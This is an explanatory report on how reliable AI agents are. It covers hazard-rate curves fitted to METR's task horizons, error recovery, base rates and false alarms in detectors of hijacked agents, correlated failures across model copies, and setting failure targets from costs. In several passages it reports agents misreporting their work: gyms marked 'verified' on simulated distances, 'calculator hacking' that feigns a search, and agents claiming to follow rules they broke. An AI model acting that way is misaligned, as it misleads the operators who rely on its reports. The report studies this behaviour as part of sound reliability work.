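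Ord changed his mind in February 2026. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, the reason was a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This adds a shape parameter *k* to the constant-hazard model:

chance of success at length *t* = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that his constant-hazard model had underestimated success rates on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimated them on shorter ones.

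Reliable operation depends on the shorter ones. Under the Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate *s* is (ln *s* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*) times the 50% horizon. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, gives ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon, where β is the steepness of the curve. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
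| Constant hazard | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds | 25% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 6.1 minutes | 36 seconds | 33% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 1.9 minutes | 6 seconds | 36% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 35% |

All four curves give a 50% success rate for 10-hour tasks, and all but the constant-hazard curve give nearly the same rate at 20 hours. But the task length at which they predict 99% success varies by a factor of 17. If this agent took over customer-service jobs that take a person 5 minutes, and the curves applied to such work, the constant-hazard curve would imply about 58 failures in the retailer's 10,000 daily interactions, and the Weibull curve about 380.

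We cannot tell from METR's data which curve is right. According to Ord, the log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible to begin with, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

METR does not report a 99% horizon. According to the same note, measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with faulty tasks making up far less than 1%. An agent that truly succeeded 99% of the time would fail only about three of those 300, so a few broken tasks could greatly distort the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and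 80% horizons, but their current length is unknown.

### Does the hazard rise or fall within a task?

Ord's revised view seems to conflict with a large study published two months later. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models through 23,392 episodes on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They concluded that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on long tasks, but measured 22.2%.

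Most of their models do not follow this pattern. Applying the same rule to their published results gives:

| Model | Success on short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Measured on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

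On medium tasks, which Khanal and colleagues treat as two short ones, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. On long tasks, eight did better than predicted and only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse. Average success was 50.5% on long tasks and did not fall further on very long ones, where it was 52.1%.

The factor of four is also doubtful. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and long ones take 30 to 120 minutes, which is at least six times as long. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, and all ten models do better than predicted. The relevant length may instead be the number of tool calls, but that varies too. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 calls, while software tasks that take a person about as long needed 15 to 25.

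Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. But if any mistake ruins the task, persistence cannot lower the success rate further. They also found that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. This could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

Both analyses compare different tasks, so neither shows how the failure rate changes during a single task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 1%. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 94.5%. If every task had that success rate per hour, 32% of 20-hour tasks would succeed. With the mix, 47% would, mostly the easier ones. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would show the failure rate falling from 5.5% per hour to about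 2% by hour 20, even though it stayed constant within each task.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks vary in difficulty, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within a task is at least 0.6. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data on single runs could distinguish these cases.

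Repeated runs of the same task can separate them, under some assumptions. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed should then equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, so the two short runs should do better. In Zhao's model, where the difficulty of each task multiplies its hazard, this gives

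pass^2 at length *t* = single-run success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*

Zhao applied the method to tens of thousands of METR's runs, from an older and a newer release of the data. The main analyses did not show a falling hazard for any model. To avoid errors caused by shared infrastructure, Zhao also compared runs launched at different times. In that comparison, all five of the most capable models in the older release showed signs of a rising hazard, but only three of five did in the newer release. When Zhao restricted the newer release to tasks with directly measured human times, none of the ten most capable models showed these signs, so the evidence for a rising hazard is far from conclusive.

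The result also assumes that a task that takes a person two hours behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and that long tasks are not inherently harder per hour than short ones. These assumptions cannot be tested with METR's data. A better test would run the same task at several lengths. Sinha et al. and Mittal did this with artificial tasks, and both found that performance got worse as a run went on, though the reasoning models in Sinha et al.'s experiments were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes.

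The two patterns therefore likely coexist. A pooled curve can flatten because the long tasks an agent completes are mostly the ones that suit it, while its chance of error rises within many individual runs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

An operator's best response depends on why the pooled 99% horizon is short. If a few kinds of task are hard from the first minute, sending those tasks to a person will help most. If the hazard rises within every run, splitting long jobs into shorter ones makes more sense.

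### Recovery

An agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, for example by noticing that an order number is wrong and looking it up again. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run is *clean* if it contains no uncorrected error, *contaminated* if it contains an error that the agent could still correct, and *failed* once the damage is irreversible. At each step, a clean run may become contaminated, and a contaminated run may return to clean, stay contaminated or fail.

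For illustration, they assumed a 3% chance of contamination at each step and a 5% chance of failure at each step while a run is contaminated, then varied the chance of recovery. The 100-step results below match their approximate figures, and the 20-step results come from the same equations.

| Chance of recovery per step | Not failed after 20 steps | Clean after 20 steps | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
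|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 54% | 11% | 5% |
| 25% | 92% | 84% | 64% | 58% |

With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so only one contamination in six leads to failure. The agent still makes new errors at the same rate per clean step, but over a long run it performs like an agent with a much lower error rate. The simple compounding formula can therefore be far too pessimistic about task completion.

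The table also shows why an operator should not assume that a run went well because it didn't fail. Without recovery, 28% of 20-step runs do not fail but still contain an error. At the retailer, such a run might end with a polite message to the customer and the wrong address on the order.

Real agents often have the information they need to recover from an error but don't use it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated with a language model (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. It was in an agent's input but never mentioned by any agent in 41 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

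Agents also failed to recover fully after a problem was noticed. An agent, tool or checker explicitly flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, including some without an explicit flag, but it never completely removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief that caused the error. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how often recovery works.

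*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Fixing one error apparently helps little if another still blocks the task. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of recovery, because an easy task makes it easier both to fix errors and to finish.

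Agents may also get better at repairing a type of mistake they have already repaired once. When the same type of error occurred twice in a run and the agent recovered both times, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases. There was little evidence that repairing one type of error helped agents repair another.

Recovery can rescue a task, but it cannot cancel a policy violation that has already happened. In terms of the three states, a violation goes straight to *failed*. For violations the correct formula is the chance of getting through every step without one:

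(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

Here *h*ₜ is the hazard rate at step *t*, which may change during the run. If it is constant, the expression reduces to the compounding formula at the start of the section, which does not allow for recovery after a failure.

Suppose that in 100 of the retailer's interactions in a day, the agent misreads an order and concludes that the customer is due a refund. In 50 of them it notices before paying, which prevents a violation. In 30 it notices after paying and gets the money back, and in the remaining 20 it never notices. The final accounts are wrong in 20 interactions (0.2%), but the agent has made improper payments in 50 (0.5%), because getting the money back reduces the harm without undoing the violation.

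Attempts to recover can add violations, such as paying the same refund twice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. The retailer's limit of 0.05% per consequential action therefore has to cover the extra actions the agent takes when it tries to recover.

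## What do base rates do to a failure rate?

A *base rate* is how often a situation or a failure occurs across all interactions. An operator needs base rates to turn a failure rate into a number of incidents, forecast live failures from a test result, and judge how many of a monitoring system's alarms are real.

### Volume

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of interactions. At the retailer's 10,000 interactions a day, a rate of 1% means 100 failures a day, 0.1% means 10, and 0.001% means about 36 a year. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

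High volume is not always a reason to demand a lower failure rate. If each failure inconveniences one customer, a retailer ten times the size has ten times the failures but also serves ten times the customers. Volume matters more when a fixed number of staff must fix the failures, or when even one failure would be intolerable. With 3.65 million interactions a year, the retailer would need a rate of about 1 in 35 million to keep the annual chance of even one failure of some disastrous kind below 10%.

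Small tests reveal little about failures this rare. At a rate of 0.001%, a pilot of 1,000 interactions has a 99% chance of showing no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also found that much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are especially likely to trigger the bad behaviour. Suppose one request in 10,000 has a wording that makes the retailer's agent fail half the time. A 1,000-interaction pilot would probably not include that wording, but the live service would receive it about once a day.

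Jones and colleagues' method estimates these risks from small tests. It measures the probability *p* that each test query produces the behaviour, even when a single attempt probably wouldn't produce it. It then converts each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. Extending the line forecasts the highest *p* in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger but too imprecise to show that an agent meets a target. The method also assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, which is often untrue.

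### From a test rate to a live rate

Suppose the retailer forbids refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase. Customers ask for such a refund in 2% of interactions, and the agent agrees to 5% of these requests. The overall violation rate is 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or 10 violations a day. A test made up only of these requests would give a violation rate of 5%.

To convert between the two rates, the retailer needs to know how often the rule applies in each setting:

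live rate = test rate × (share of live interactions where the rule applies) / (share of test cases where it applies)

If half the test cases involved the card rule, the test failure rate would be 2.5%, and multiplying by 2%/50% would again give 0.1%. The retailer can also divide its live rate of 0.1% by 2% to get the failure rate of 5% per occasion.

The calculation applies to one rule at a time. If an agent has ten such rules and breaks each one in 0.1% of interactions, it could break at least one of them in up to 1% of interactions.

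The conversion fails if the mix of requests changes or if the live requests differ in difficulty from the test cases:

| Situation | Interactions where the card rule applies | Violations per occasion | Violations a day | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual traffic | 200 | 5% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Three times as many such requests | 600 | 5% | 30 | 0.3% |
| Usual requests plus 100 from fraudsters with a trick that works half the time | 300 | 20% | 60 | 0.6% |

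Only the number of requests has changed in the second row, while both factors have risen in the third. Fraudsters who find a weak spot will come back to it and tell others, so past traffic is a poor guide to how often they will use it. The retailer should therefore consider the 5% rate per occasion and the worst rate a determined tester can produce, even when the overall rate looks negligible.

Developers often choose test cases because they are hard, which makes the conversion even less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists tests with challenging prompts separately from those with representative ones. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and cautions that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Converting those error rates into live ones requires a measure of how common such cases are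 in production.

A developer with an existing service can instead test a new model on a sample of real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

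The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates Williams and colleagues later measured. Where the real rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, replaying traffic predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the tests with challenging prompts did so in 7. But assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed between models.

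The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the replay differed from the live system, for example in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests the mix of ordinary conversations is fairly stable from one release to the next. The result is less reassuring for agents, because their results depend on tools and records that are hard to reproduce, and because replayed traffic doesn't include tricks that fraudsters haven't discovered yet.

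### Why most alarms are false

Base rates also determine how far an operator can trust its alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's consequential actions is a violation. The retailer installs a detector that catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of good actions. Write *V* for a violation and *A* for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(*V* | *A*) = P(*V*) × P(*A* | *V*) / [P(*V*) × P(*A* | *V*) + P(not *V*) × P(*A* | not *V*)]

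= 0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 1.8%

The agent takes 20,000 consequential actions a day, of which 2 are violations. The detector catches 1.8 of them on average, but it also flags 0.5% of the other 19,998 actions, which adds about 100 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 57 identifies a real violation.

People tend to overlook this effect, an error known as the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) argues that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the performance of software that watches computer networks for break-ins. His longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so the base rate is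 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 daily events of 10 records each. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, the system would raise one false alarm a day. About two-thirds of its alarms would be correct if it caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the system caught every intrusion. He concluded that a useful system needed a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events. Several detectors he reviewed had rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close.

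Axelsson based this standard partly on the assumption that a security officer could tolerate half the alarms being false, and he thought even that was generous. He relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. His base rate was also an assumption, and the required false-alarm rate scales with it, so 1 in 100,000 is not a universal requirement. Violations are five times as common at the retailer as intrusions were in his example, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000 would serve the same purpose. The retailer would then get one false alarm a day alongside its 1.8 real ones.

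His broader conclusion holds for the retailer too. Catching 95% of violations instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 1.8% to 1.9%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 15%.

Recent work on monitoring AI agents has the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. In the test sets that contained both good and bad cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were bad, far more than an operator would expect to see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed runs whose alarms were right at least 97% of the time, on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed.

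The table compares the retailer's imaginary detector with one from each paper, using their published detection and false alarm rates. A "case" is a single action for the retailer and a whole run for the other two.

| Detector | Bad cases caught | False alarms on good cases | Alarms right if 50% of cases are bad | If 5% are bad | If 1% are bad | If 0.01% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer (illustrative) | 90% | 0.5% | 99% | 90% | 65% | 1.8% |
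| *Structural Baselines* | 63% | 10% | 86% | 25% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | 77% | 19% | 80% | 17% | 4% | 0.04% |

All three detectors seem reasonably accurate on a balanced test set, but at a 2% attack rate, the one in the last row would raise 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

The false-alarm rate itself depends on the mix of harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that this detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. If 2% of sessions were attacks, between 4% and 12% of its alarms would be correct, depending on that mix. An operator who tests a detector on routine refunds could get far more false alarms during a product recall, when many legitimate refunds look unusual.

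A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. The retailer's staff could check 102 alarms a day, but not 20,000 actions, and checking the alarms would catch nine out of ten violations. This works only if staff keep taking the alarms seriously when 56 out of 57 are false. If the detector blocks actions automatically instead, it will refuse legitimate requests from 100 customers a day.

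Alarms are also a poor way to measure the failure rate. If the retailer counted every alarm as a violation, it would estimate a rate of 0.5%, about 50 times the true 0.01%. It could correct for false alarms with the formula

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

but only if it knew the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.4% when it was really 0.5%, it would estimate a violation rate of 0.12%, still 12 times too high. For rare violations, the retailer needs people to check a sample of the alarms, and some of the actions that raised none.

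### When copies fail together

An average failure rate of 0.1% gives the retailer 3,650 failures a year. If failures are independent, there will be about 10 a day, and more than 20 on only about one day in 600. But the average would be the same if 3,650 of one day's 10,000 interactions went wrong and there were no failures the rest of the year. A refund team that can deal with 10 mistakes a day would manage in the first case but be overwhelmed in the second.

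Agents are prone to the second pattern because an operator usually runs many copies of one model with the same instructions and tools. Ten copies are likely to misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, while ten employees may misread it in several different ways. Researchers call widespread reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and showed that a shared system can look best to each decision-maker while making their failures coincide.

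Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this effect by having ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on the answers to two-choice questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean they always erred together. All ten were right together, or wrong together, far more often than independent errors would produce. To express this as a number of independent forecasters, they used the formula

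effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of copies and ρ the correlation. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were worth hardly more.

Copies that answered separately were almost as correlated, at 0.68 on average across four model families. The correlation between different families was 0.40. Begin and colleagues traced much of the effect to a stage of training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. When two models differed only in this stage, the correlation was 0.24 to 0.46 higher for the one that had gone through it. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and answered questions about common misconceptions, so the exact numbers may not apply to a customer-service agent.

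Because of this correlation, a copy of the agent is also a weak check on its work. Suppose the agent and a checker each misjudge 10% of refunds. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same refund 1% of the time. That rate would be 7.3% with a correlation of 0.70, and 4.6% even with a correlation of 0.40.

It is harder to say how much of this similarity comes from the models and how much from the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, even though three different companies made them. But two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because each outcome would give both the same error. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such finding depends on how one expects independent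 models to behave and on which models and questions one compares. An operator can partly set this dispute aside, because models will still fail together on a question that is hard for all of them.

These studies gave every copy the same question, whereas the retailer's copies talk to different customers, so their failures will coincide only if something affects many interactions at once. At high volume, even a weak correlation can matter. If failures in any two interactions on the same day had a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation of the daily count would rise from about 3 to more than 10. Days with 30 failures would then not be unusual, even though the average would still be 10.

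A software fault is one such link. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests to the wrong servers. According to FAUN.dev, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour on August 31. An operator who measured the error rate in early August would have had no warning of that increase.

An unusual outside event can have the same effect. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo cars froze mid-ride (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that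 so many requested a check at once that a backlog delayed the responses. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. Staff who approve an agent's riskier actions could face the same kind of backlog when their approval is most needed.

A database update at the retailer might change the date format so that every old order looked recent. The agent would then pay all 400 of the day's late refund requests instead of the usual 40, and every copy of the agent would make the same mistake until someone noticed.

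Insurers worry about this on a larger scale because many companies rely on the same few models. Tom's Hardware quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, as saying that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a failure further upstream that caused a thousand losses at once. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale, so in addition to a target for the average, it needs a limit on how much can go wrong in a day, such as a cap on total refunds that halts the agent until a person reviews it.

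## How can a target be worked out from the cost of a failure?

An operator can derive a target by comparing what the agent earns with what its failures cost. Let *b* be the gain each time the agent handles an interaction instead of a member of staff, *p* the chance that it fails, and *L* the loss from one failure. Assume for now that staff make no mistakes. The average net gain per interaction is then *b* − *pL*, so automation pays as long as

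*p* × *L* < *b*, or equivalently *p* < *b*/*L*

Suppose the retailer gains $5 per interaction. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.) If each failure is a wrong refund that costs $100, the agent breaks even at a failure rate of 5%. If each failure is a data leak that costs $50,000, it breaks even at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

At these rates the retailer would earn nothing from the agent, because 500 wrong refunds or one leak a day would cancel out the daily gain of $50,000. If the retailer is willing to lose only a tenth of that gain to failures, both limits become ten times stricter, and it could accept wrong refunds in 0.5% of interactions (50 a day) or leaks in 1 in 100,000 (one every ten days).

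The loss from a failure is usually larger than the amount paid out. The agent wrongly pays 40 late refunds a day, averaging $30 each. If the staff time to sort out each one costs another $70, *L* is $100 and the daily cost is $4,000 instead of $1,200.

Operators also have to measure gains and losses from the same starting point. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a mistake of this kind in a published dataset on bank loans. The dataset assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same cost. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it credited the $5 only to successful interactions and then added the lost $5 to the cost of each failure.

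*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark of delivery robots' economic performance, applies the break-even rule to a robot that earns $3.49 per run. At each rate below, that kind of failure alone would use up the revenue. The injury grades come from a standard medical scale.

| Failure | Cost of each | Break-even rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled food | $35 | 9.8% |
| Minor injury to a pedestrian | $94 | 3.7% |
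| Damaged property | $116 | 3.0% |
| Moderate injury | $667 | 0.52% |
| Serious injury | $2,879 | 0.12% |

A robot that stayed at half of each of these rates would still lose money, because its failures would cost two and a half times its revenue.

### One budget for several kinds of failure

An operator can avoid that trap by making all severity classes share one budget. If *f* is the fraction of the gain that it is willing to lose, the targets must satisfy

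*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … ≤ *f* × *b*

With *f* at 10%, the retailer has $0.50 per interaction to spend on failures, or $5,000 a day. It might divide the money like this:

| Failure | Loss from each | Budget per interaction | Target | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error, such as a wrong address | $10 | $0.20 | 2% | 200 a day |
| Wrong refund | $100 | $0.20 | 0.2% | 20 a day |
| Data leak | $50,000 | $0.10 | 1 in 500,000 | One every 50 days |

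The agent's 40 wrong refunds a day, or 0.4% of interactions, would have met the 0.5% limit that applied when refunds were the only possible failure, but they are twice the 0.2% target under the shared budget. If all the wrong refunds came from the 2 consequential actions in each interaction, the retailer would need to cut the failure rate per action to 0.1%.

The formula doesn't determine how to divide the budget. The cheapest approach is to tighten whichever target saves the most for the next dollar spent on prevention. If $100 a day would prevent either two wrong refunds or five wrong addresses, the refunds should come first, because preventing them saves $200 instead of $50.

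*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development, recommends treating autonomy as a privilege with separate budgets for computing costs, risk and human attention. An operator would choose the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting a weighted cost for each. The retailer should therefore subtract from *b* the cost of the time supervisors spend answering the agent's questions and investigating its mistakes. If that time cost $2 per interaction, *b* would fall from $5 to $3 and every target would have to be 40% lower.

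### When to hand a case to a person

An average failure rate can be acceptable even though some cases are too risky to automate. Suppose 9,000 of the retailer's daily interactions are easy, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong refund, and 1,000 are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is 1.09%, far below the break-even rate of 5%. The retailer would still do better by giving the hard cases to staff:

| Who handles what | Wrong refunds a day | Net gain a day |
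|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 109 | $39,100 |
| Staff take the 1,000 hard cases | 9 | $44,100 |
| Staff take 1,000 cases chosen at random | 98 | $35,190 |

The general rule compares two costs. Letting the agent act has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, where *p* is now the chance of failure in this particular case. Handing the case over costs *d*, the extra expense of using a person. The agent should therefore hand over whenever

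*p* > *d*/*L*

With *d* at $5, the agent should not issue a $100 refund if its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the original version of this rule, for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, for example, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

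Elkan's more general principle is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting against the most likely explanation. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. Most of the payments it refuses near those thresholds will be legitimate.

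The rule works only if the agent, or some other software, can identify the cases likely to go wrong. In the table above, handing over cases at random is worse than handing over none, because the retailer pays for the extra staff time but avoids few failures. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* says that estimating when a model is wrong may be just as important as its average performance.

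The estimate does not have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that it only matters whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, so a system with an 80% threshold makes the same decision at 88% confidence as at 96%. But an agent that puts its chance of error at 1% when it is really 10% will keep cases that it should hand off. Some agents also break a rule and then report that they followed it, so an operator should not rely on their reports alone.

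*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, such as a refund request to which two rules seem to apply, or it may be unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a request on the first day of a product recall. Many standard models can estimate how ambiguous a case is but cannot recognise that it is new, so they may be most overconfident on new cases.

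Confidence estimates also don't help much with very expensive failures. For a $50,000 leak, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and the retailer would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to check whether the agent's estimates are accurate at that level. It makes more sense to hand every action of a certain type, such as exporting customer records, to a person, regardless of the agent's estimate.

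*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) measures the effect of stricter thresholds using the event log of a business process. It finds that they raise the share of cases completed safely but take more staff time, because people have to step in more often. The log alone is enough for a rough estimate of this trade-off, so an operator can make one before building an agent.

### Where expected cost is not enough

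The shared budget allows the retailer about seven data leaks a year. Together they would cost $365,000, against an annual gain of $18.25 million, so by expected cost alone they are worth accepting. Few retailers would agree, and the calculation does omit several important factors.

The average loss may be unknown. If one leak in a hundred cost $20 million instead of $50,000, the average would be about $250,000 and the target would have to be five times stricter. At seven leaks a year, the retailer might not see a leak of that size for over a decade. The formula stops working if nobody can set an upper limit on the loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if an AI model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of that outcome would seem infinite. If the loss were infinite, no failure rate above zero would be acceptable.

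The operator's own loss also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a leak costs the retailer $50,000 and its customers another $500,000 in fraud and wasted time. Counting both losses would lower the break-even rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 110,000. The problem is worse for the delivery robot, which breaks even with one serious injury to a pedestrian in every 825 runs. Putting a higher price on injuries would lower that rate, but pedestrians would still bear a risk so that someone else could have a cheaper delivery. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, observes that people put at risk, particularly if they don't benefit from it, may judge the precautions differently from those who create the risk.

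In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, raises a similar objection. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough saving could justify any chance of harm to a particular person. HSE believes that society considers some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits.

A company must meet its legal duties even when breaking them would be profitable. If the law requires the retailer to check a customer's identity before disclosing an address, the retailer can't skip the check because the expected fine is small. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines online platforms, data protection and financial services, and concludes that current rules put nearly all the responsibility on the company using the AI, even for risks that its suppliers created.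 A single failure can also breach several sets of rules.

The law doesn't usually demand a failure rate of zero. Reed and colleagues describe legal regimes in which responsibility largely depends on whether a company identified foreseeable risks and took proportionate precautions. They argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards cannot be enough, and that companies need technical limits on what the agent can do. A legal duty may therefore require a safeguard, such as software that blocks any disclosure without an identity check, instead of a target failure rate.

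Irreversible actions need extra caution because the operator's estimates may be wrong. If wrong addresses turn out to cost ten times what the retailer thought, it can correct the remaining ones and change its target, but it cannot recover deleted records that have no backup. HSE likewise requires more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends a check before every irreversible action as well as at regular intervals.

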